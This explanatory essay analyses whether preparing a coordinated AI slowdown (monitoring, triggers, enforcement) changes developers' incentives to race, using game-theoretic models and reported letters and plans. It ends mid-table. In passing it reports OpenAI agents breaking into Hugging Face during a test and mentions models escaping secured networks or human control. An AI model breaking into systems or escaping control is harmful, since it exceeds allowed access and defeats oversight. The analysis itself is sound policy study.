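# Does preparing for a coordinated AI slowdown change developers' incentives to race?

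## What a slowdown capability is and why developers asked for one

A coordinated AI slowdown binds several developers at once to reduce the rate at which their AI systems gain capabilities. A pause reduces that rate to zero. A slowdown capability (readiness, for short) is the monitoring, legal permission, decision rules and enforcement that would let several developers slow down together at short notice. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world lacked the tools for this and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

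The developers asked for the ability to slow down, but they did not ask anybody to do so. Either can exist without the other. A company can stop a training run alone, with no agreement, and a full set of tools can sit unused for years. An unused tool looks harmless, which made the request easy to support. But companies and governments act on what they expect, and building the tools may change what they expect. The question is whether preparing for a slowdown can change how fast developers move before any slowdown begins, and if so, whether it makes them faster or slower.

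Racing means developing capabilities faster than a developer would choose if its rivals were certain to hold back. The racing incentive is what a developer expects to gain by racing rather than holding back, minus the cost and the risk. Much of that gain comes from the lead, which is how far one developer's best system is ahead of its rival's, in capability or in months. If a company finishes a model in March that its nearest rival can match only in September, its lead is six months. A slowdown capability that nobody has used can still matter to that company today, because it may change how much the lead will be worth later.

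### The parts of the capability

*When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These are three of the six parts of a slowdown capability. The other three are monitoring, legal permission and enforcement.

Monitoring lets each developer see what the others are doing. An outside inspector who works at the company and has access to its training systems might notice a large run that the company had promised not to start. Anthropic treats monitoring as an especially hard problem. Companies can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and the inputs to training have many ordinary uses. We can call it a secret advance when a developer claims to be holding back but trains in private.

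A slowdown capability also includes legal permission, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how much they will produce. For example, a written exemption could allow a few named companies to discuss their training schedules.

The trigger is the event, measurement or decision that starts the slowdown, such as a test in which a model breaks out of a secured network unaided. If the slowdown is a numerical limit, it also needs a baseline, which is the level of compute or capability that the limit is measured from. For example, a limit of 10% above last year's level means little until someone has recorded that level.

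Somebody then has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, because the company whose model failed the test will often have reason to dispute the result. A panel of outside evaluators or a government office could do this. Enforcement means consequences for a developer that carries on regardless, such as a fine or a claim for breach of contract. There also have to be rules for ending the slowdown. Perhaps every developer resumes on the same day once the panel has confirmed a fix, or the limit lapses after six months unless the panel renews it.

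### How the request arose

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had already worked out how such parts might fit together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
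2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how the pause is enforced. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In another, the developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In a third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any one model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The other companies could learn of a failure directly, through a public announcement,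 or through a third party such as the auditor.

Alaga and Schuett did not claim to know how high to set the threshold for a failure that triggers a pause. A pause is so intrusive that the threshold ought to be very high, but setting it too high would let a dangerous model through. They also noted that a developer that may have to pause should prepare by planning what else to run on its idle computers, and should avoid promising customers a release date.

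That scheme responds to a single dangerous model. By 2026 the worry had shifted to the speed of progress itself because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It added that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity and that people still choose the problems. In its essay, Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs its successor entirely by itself, which it said did not yet exist, while others apply it to the process already under way. In either sense, recursive self-improvement strengthens the incentive to race as well as the reason to slow down. If the best current system does much of the work on the next one, a developer that is a few months ahead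 may pull further ahead.

Anthropic argued in June that the world would be better off with the ability to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. It also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little value in pausing alone, because that would change little besides which developer was ahead. It also argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

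The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The letter's single request is that the US government support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the full text. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

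The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The list was not a survey of the industry. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, puts the signatories at just under 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of the Google and DeepMind total, though he notes that a far higher share of the best-known people signed. He also found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

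The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. But the public comments that 70 signatories left, preserved in akrolsmir's copy, show a wider range of views. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban, and Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose from slowing collectively. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the present pace was dangerous but wanted the option in case it became so.

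Others signed despite misgivings about the tools. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be expansive. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many slowdown proposals concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

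Dawn Song of Meta distinguished most carefully between being able to slow down and actually slowing down. She called pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and said it might never be necessary, but argued that people cannot safely invent it during a crisis. Building the capacity, she wrote, "is not the same as deciding when, or whether, to use it".

That distinction let people with such different views sign the same letter, and it drew criticism for the same reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity, called "pace" a weasel word. thezvi replied that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop". Lauren Deason of Meta, who did sign, wrote that the phrase needed much more clarity.

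Few of the comments discuss what the tools might do before anyone uses them, but two suggest that some of the benefit would come from asking for the tools and building them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and he wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various companies could see that the others also thought a slowdown was necessary.

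The letter had asked for tools, but Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, dates the essay to 12 September. Amodei argued that recursive self-improvement had sped up progress since the summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He described pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, and added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

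Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators. Each company gives an outside team ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The plan thus begins with monitoring, one of the six parts, and Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for others.

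Altman said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not be a slowdown in the sense used here, because the systems inside the companies would keep improving. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, had also warned that governance could slow the public's access "without slowing the frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislation is pending, and that he backs restrictions on advanced chips going to China so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

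### Extra time and the structure of the race

Amodei also says he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. This objection can be made exact using the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world must pass through a dangerous stage lasting two years at a hazard of 5% a year. The chance of catastrophe is then just under 10%. A slowdown that stretched the stage to four years without making any year safer would raise it to almost 19%, and the yearly hazard would have to fall by about half to cancel that increase. Extra time before the dangerous stage begins adds much less risk. Amodei has in mind this earlier kind of slowdown, which would give developers an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical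 levels of capability.

Many people in the industry want that time, but the experts whom Nolan consulted in July said that no single company can credibly slow down on its own without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

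The stag hunt, another model from game theory, fits some of the same facts. In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Both can then keep holding back without penalties, as long as each is confident enough that the other will too.

How much monitoring can achieve depends on whether the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring alone achieves little, because a developer that sees its rival holding back still gains by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or a rule that removes the gain from winning. In a stag hunt, good monitoring may be nearly enough. Anthropic's June essay contains evidence for both. The company expected to slow if others verifiably did, as a player in a stag hunt would. It also described an enormous incentive to defect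 secretly, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead. The two statements are compatible if cheating benefits a developer only while it stays hidden, in which case better monitoring could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a public promise to slow if everyone else does is easy to make, even for a company that intends to race.

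People disagree about how preparing for a slowdown affects the race before anyone slows. One view is that it makes racing less profitable, because a developer that expects a slowdown to shrink the value of its lead has less reason to spend money building that lead. Another is that it lets developers who are already willing to slow do so together, since each can check that the others are complying. A third, more worried view is that it speeds up the race, as developers hurry to get ahead before the limit arrives and rivals see the preparations as hostile or alarming. The last is that it changes little, because the money at stake, the rivalry between states and doubt that anyone would ever impose a slowdown matter more than the tools.

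## The view that readiness makes racing less profitable

Building a lead in AI is expensive, and most of the return comes later, through customers, investment and a head start on the next model. A developer that expects a slowdown before then has to consider how much of that return it would still get. On this view, readiness deters racing because a working slowdown capability makes a slowdown more likely, and a slowdown can hurt a developer that raced. Its rivals may catch up while it waits, and the data centres it built for larger training runs may stand idle. If it ignores the slowdown, others may punish it.

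The same prospect could weaken the incentive to race for a developer that races mainly because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. If a slowdown would shrink every lead, coming second would be less dangerous, and the developer could be more willing to let its rival go first.

### The expected gain from racing

Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose racing costs a developer c and wins it a lead worth B, both in billions of dollars and both compared with holding back. Let r be the chance that the slowdown capability works when somebody wants to use it, and w the chance that somebody does want to use it while the lead still matters. The chance of a slowdown is then q = r × w. If the slowdown comes, the lead is worth only kB, and the developer loses a further F in penalties and idle assets. Racing pays if

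B × [1 − q(1 − k)] − qF > c

The left-hand side is the expected gain from racing before subtracting its cost. With no chance of a slowdown, it is simply B.

Take B = 10, c = 7, k = 0.25, F = 2 and w = 0.5. A slowdown would destroy 7.5 of the lead's value and cost the developer another 2, so it would lose 9.5 in all. The expected gain falls as the capability becomes more reliable:

| Chance that the capability works (r) | Chance of a slowdown (q) | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
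|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.53 | 2.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 8.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 7.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 6.20 | −0.80 |

Raising r from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the expected gain from about 9.5 to 6.2. Since 6.2 is less than the cost of 7, the developer does better to hold back, even though no slowdown has happened yet. Holding back becomes the better choice once r passes about 0.63.

Better tools alone cannot make racing unprofitable. With these numbers, racing becomes unprofitable only when q exceeds about 0.32. If w is 0.3, q is only 0.3 even when the capability is certain to work, so the developer still races. The very high threshold that Alaga and Schuett wanted for triggering a pause may be right, but it lowers w and weakens the deterrent. But r and w may rise together, since a government is more likely to call for a slowdown it expects to work.

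All of these quantities are the developer's own estimates, so even an excellent monitoring system won't deter companies if they think no president would use it, and a poor one may deter them for a while if they overrate it.

The calculation also counts only money the developer has yet to spend. If 5 of the 7 has already gone into buildings and chips, finishing the race costs 2 and brings in 6.2. Axios describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and companies have already committed much of the money. Readiness therefore gives them more reason to cancel the next data centre than to abandon one that is nearly finished.

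### How much of the lead would survive

Whether readiness deters racing depends on k, the share of the lead kept. A higher chance of a slowdown lowers the gain from racing only if k is below 1 + F/B, which is 1.2 here. At 1.2, the slowdown adds 2 to the value of the lead and costs the developer 2 in penalties and idle assets, so readiness doesn't change the gain from racing. If k is above 1.2, readiness gives the developer a reason to speed up.

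Racing becomes less attractive below 1.2, but it may still be profitable. With r at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, racing becomes unprofitable only if k is below 0.45. If a slowdown left the lead intact (k = 1), the expected gain would be 9.2, and F would have to rise from 2 to more than 7.5 to deter the developer.

The kind of slowdown therefore matters a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by borrowing the leader's discoveries, which initially account for 81% of its progress. If the leader halts alone, the follower catches up in 12 months. This takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to borrow as it closes the gap. These figures describe a scenario built partly on another group's guesses, and other estimates differ. Scher, Abecassis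 and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On either estimate, a leader that stopped alone would lose its lead within a year.

A common ceiling on capability could have a similar effect even though it binds everyone. If the ceiling is set at the leader's present level, the leader stops at once while the follower keeps going until it catches up, so k is low. If all developers instead freeze at their current levels, the gap in capability stays the same and k is closer to 1. Even then, the lead may lose some of its value because the stock of computing power keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to reach the frozen leader falls from 12 months to under six after two years, so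 a lead valued for the year's warning it gave would lose about half its value.

A slowdown that wipes out leads is the best deterrent to building them, but a leading developer has the least reason to accept it. In June, Anthropic objected to a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up, which amounts to asking for a high k. Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips from China while others slow down amounts to the same request. The developers that asked for the capability may therefore help design a version that does little to discourage their own racing.

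Idle data centres add less to the threat than they seem to. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay in starting up would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. That is a modest share, and the estimate assumes that the data centre earns nothing for a year. In a slowdown of training, a company could rent out the chips or use them to serve customers and do safety research. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research, so about half would need a new use. The losses would be greatest for a company that had built far more capacity than its customers could use, which is the kind of company the deterrent is meant to influence.

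### When racing brings the slowdown closer

The argument is stronger if racing makes the trigger more likely. A developer in a hurry may test less, give its agents more freedom and train larger models before it understands the last ones. Any of these could produce the failed test or public accident that starts a slowdown. Suppose racing raises w from 0.5 to 0.8. With r at 0.8, the chance of a slowdown becomes 0.64, and the expected gain drops from 6.2 to 3.9. Racing is now no longer worthwhile once r passes 0.4, so a much less reliable capability would be enough to remove the incentive to race.

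The second reason is that caution can protect a developer's existing lead if the slowdown depends on accidents, but not if it would come on a fixed date whatever anyone did. Suppose a developer would lose 9.5 in a slowdown and is considering a risky step that would raise w by 0.1. The step adds about 0.1 to its expected loss when r is 0.1, and nearly 0.8 when r is 0.8. Greater readiness therefore makes the expected loss from the same step eight times as large, which gives the developer a reason to be careful without any new rule on how it must train.

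A shared trigger weakens this effect. Under the single-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, every developer pauses if one model fails, so the developer responsible bears only part of the resulting losses. A company in third place might even welcome a pause that stops the two ahead of it. An extra penalty for the developer whose model failed would make it bear more of the losses, but would also give it a reason to hide the failure.

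Rivals may be able to deter each other from racing to some extent, even without government enforcement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full racing. A firm that is ahead races until its capability exceeds the safe level by a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. When the two are level, both pause unless they are too far above the safe level, in which case both race. The threat of a mutual race later can give both a reason to go slowly now. If real firms behave this way, readiness deserves credit only for restraint beyond what they would have shown anyway. But because the firm behind never holds back in the model, there is still a lot of racing for outside enforcement to prevent.

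### Penalties, and taking away the gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not in any state's own interest. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race.

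They then change the payoffs one at a time. Racing raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war and AI that escapes human control, so the payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1. The winner may not gain as much power as it hopes, so the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3. Cooperation lets both sides share safety work and lowers the chance of war, so the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. The resulting game is a stag hunt. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, and they come from the argument rather than from measurement. Even in the final version, a state that is certain its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what such a state should do.

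They argue that enforcement can lower the payoff to racing alone. If breaking an agreement leaves a developer worse off than keeping it, the cautious developer gains a competitive advantage. They do not think this would be easy. Because so much is at stake, the penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to quite small breaches, and they found few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

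Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful about threats of force. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed that rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow progress at the frontier for a time. But as algorithms and chips improved, a developer would eventually no longer need a data centre large enough for an enemy to find and hit. If security also improved enough to defeat sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles would remain, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside one building could start a war. The scheme also works only if every important decision-maker already believes in the threat.

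The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes Scher and colleagues, has drafted penalties in far more detail. The treaty annexed to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

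Each government would punish its own researchers and companies for forbidden work, severely enough to deter them. If a member state broke the rules, a council initially made up of the United States and China could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. States could go further with what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a measured action, and the state carrying it out would have to announce the conditions under which it would stop.

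Treaties often leave such threats unstated. The MIRI team spells them out because it thinks deterrence is central to making the agreement work and that clear incentives deter better. It also wants the threat to deter leaders who do not believe that superintelligence is dangerous and so will not stop for their own safety.

Some of the draft's measures are meant to stop a breach from succeeding, rather than to punish it. If chips sit in a few known buildings, other states can watch them and disable them quickly, so a state that tries to race ahead can expect to fail. In the inequality, fines and sanctions raise F, while being able to switch off the chips lowers k for anybody who breaks the rules. The withdrawal clause applies the same idea to a state that wants to leave, which must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making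 equipment. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it moved towards superintelligence. The team admits that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. It mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's chips.

The threat to restart development deters cheating only if the other government would carry it out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government responds to a rival's secret advance by restarting development only if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines rules built into chips, points out that a side that detects cheating can respond at once by abandoning the agreement too. This limits what the cheater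 gains, unless it has secretly prepared a way around the restrictions and its rival needs time to do the same. Both responses depend on detecting the breach in time, which is a separate problem.

Most of these penalties are for breaking a slowdown once it exists. A company that races beforehand and stops on the day the treaty takes effect breaks no rule. The MIRI draft would let it keep offering its existing models, though it could not give them much further training. For such a company, F consists only of idle assets, and k may be fairly high because customers would keep paying for a better model that nobody was allowed to surpass. Strong penalties make the slowdown more likely to hold, which raises r, but they do not punish the earlier years of racing. To discourage that racing, the designers would need a rule that takes away the benefit of an early lead, such as a ceiling low enough to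 cover existing models.

Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. For a developer making plans in 2026, w is therefore low, so even severe penalties on paper have little effect on its incentives.

### Developers the threat would not stop

Deterrence is least effective against a developer that expects to win before anyone can slow it down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how this could happen between countries. A small early lead in AI capabilities might compound into a much larger one, and some writers have claimed that the winner could then get its way in every domain indefinitely. Such a winner would have little to fear from fines or sanctions, because the states that imposed them could no longer enforce them.

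In the earlier illustration, with r at 0.8, a developer that achieves such a win first would keep the full 10. Otherwise, its expected gain is still 6.2. A 21% chance of winning first is enough to make racing worthwhile again. If a decisive win is worth 40, a reasonable value for control of the most powerful technology in the world, the chance needs to be only about 2.4%. Even a fairly good slowdown capability may therefore not deter a developer that believes it has a small chance of winning decisively first.

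One way to answer this developer is to dispute its forecast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a developer may have to be many steps ahead to dominate, perhaps at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A lead that size is hard to hold because rivals can copy published methods, train their own systems on the leader's outputs or steal the model. Current security at the leading companies could not stop a determined state from stealing it. A state that thought it was about to lose might attack the data centre. Very fast progress would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI and gain nothing. These points lower both the chance of a decisive win and its value, but none of them reliably brings the chance below 2.4%.

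The other way to discourage racing is to make it look more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, each prefers to pause even if the other races. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable even if the states fear catastrophe less. That supports the case for readiness, because a slowdown that shrinks leads also shrinks the winner's advantage. But racing persists when the two states are nearly level and when both are confident that superintelligence is possible. Deterrence is therefore weakest under these conditions, and many people at the leading companies believe they are in them.

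Impatience also weakens the threat. Suppose the developer benefits from the lead now and the slowdown, if it comes, is two years away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected loss of 3.8 is worth 3.1 today, still just enough to deter racing. Above about 12.5%, racing is profitable. If the slowdown is four years away, racing becomes profitable at a rate of about 6%, and ordinary companies often require a higher return than that on an investment. A start-up that must impress investors within the year or run out of money will discount the future far more steeply, so a penalty in 2030 may barely affect its plans.

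## The view that readiness lets willing developers slow together

Some developers may slow down without a threat. In a stag hunt, each company is willing to hold back if it has good grounds to believe that its rivals will too. Readiness could provide those grounds through inspections, legal permission to agree on limits, and a known trigger for the slowdown. Unlike deterrence, this kind of assurance can work even if no developer would lose its lead or pay a fine in a slowdown.

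At least two heads of leading companies have said they would favour a pause if their rivals joined it. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to give regulation and society time to catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard. In July, Semafor reported that Hassabis wanted a US standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

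### How sure a developer has to be

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). In the example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither races.

If you expect your rival to race, you have two reasons to race too, because finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a world you prefer if humanity survives. If your rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world afterwards may not be worth that increase.

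Those three percentages are Carlsmith's, but he puts no values on the outcomes, so the values here are invented. Suppose survival is worth 1 if you lead, 0.7 if the two countries share the lead and 0.3 if the rival leads, while extinction is worth 0. Assume also that you finish first whenever you race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
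| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

Holding back is better than racing if the rival also holds back, and much worse if it doesn't. If p is your estimate of the chance that the rival holds back, you hold back when 0.63p + 0.12(1 − p) is more than 0.50, which requires p to be above about 75%. At 70% you race, even though you would prefer that neither side did. If an inspector's report raised your estimate to 80%, you would hold back, though your preferences would be the same.

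Two countries cannot both finish first, so the assumption overstates the value of racing. If each has an even chance of winning, racing against a country that also races is worth 0.31 rather than 0.50, and the confidence you need falls to about 59%.

If you value the shared outcome too little, racing is better for you even when you are certain your rival will hold back. Let v be the value of that outcome. Holding back together is worth 0.9v, which is less than the 0.50 from racing alone once v drops below about 0.56. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. With even chances of winning, you would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race as long as v is above about 0.34, so between 0.34 and 0.56 you are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A government might put v in that range if it expected its rival to use a share of the lead against it. Penalties could then restore the stag hunt,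 as could terms that made sharing the lead more attractive.

Monitoring also reduces what you lose by trusting a rival that then races. Suppose you hold back, see the rival start to race, and restart early enough to keep a 25% chance of finishing first. Holding back against a racer is then worth about 0.22 instead of 0.12, and you need only 42% confidence that the rival is sincere, rather than 59%, to justify holding back. If you could restart without losing ground, you would lose nothing by trusting the rival first, so any chance that it was sincere would justify holding back.

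Carlsmith points out that the incentives could favor slowing down even more, because a second racer may add its own risk of extinction to that of the first. If both developers built their systems and each system could go wrong independently, humanity would have only a 20% chance of survival, and joining the race would be worth 0.13, compared with 0.12 for staying out. With slightly worse odds, holding back would be the best choice even against a rival that raced.

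In other models too, developers need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which each of two developers chooses to develop either always safely or always unsafely. Both choose unsafe development when its maximum risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, and both choose safety when it is above about 92.1%. Between those levels, both choosing safety and both choosing unsafe development are stable outcomes. The payoffs imply that a developer facing a 55% risk should be about 85% sure that its rival will develop safely before doing so itself, whereas one facing a 70% risk need only be 40% sure. A shared test that convinced both developers of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections.

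### The case for having the option

Carlsmith's essay supports "building the brakes", his term for developing the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Safety research takes time, and if humanity could survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then without that ability it would have no way to survive them.

Carlsmith also estimates when a delay would be worthwhile. Safe advanced AI could prevent many deaths and protect civilisation from other disasters, and a delay would postpone those benefits. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a few years of delay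 could easily meet that standard, though perhaps not decades, and he objects to demanding something close to proof of safety before work resumes.

The rules for resuming also affect assurance. A company that fears a slowdown will never end has a reason to race before it starts, even if it trusts its rivals. Carlsmith proposes applying restraint separately at each level of capability, with a way for developers to qualify for the next one. Within one country, companies could give a regulator confidential evidence of safety and keep competing. This would be much harder between the United States and China, because inspections could help whichever government was cheating, and each would worry that reviewers would pass its technical secrets to a hidden project on the other side.

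Where racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling. Time's *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob. Carlsmith makes the same point about countries that treat a rival's defection as certain. If he is right, visible work on the tools could make restraint more likely even before they are finished, as long as rivals see the work as a sign of willingness to slow down.

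A commitment that is hard to abandon is more convincing than a statement. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in their model, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. Without such a commitment, companies may race even when they expect artificial general intelligence to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they raced. A company that gives inspectors lasting access and agrees to a binding trigger for slowing down has made its promise harder to abandon than one that only states it in an interview.

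### When two firms can pace each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia work out when two firms would slow down for profit alone. In their model, each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

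There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and the follower's capability does not add to it.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so risk is the only reason to slow down.

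In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing profile, a leader may wait for its racing rival to catch up, and once they are level and on the threshold, both advance at exactly speed g and run no risk. Fudenberg and Koh ask when each profile is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy. They first consider strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold.

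The answer depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
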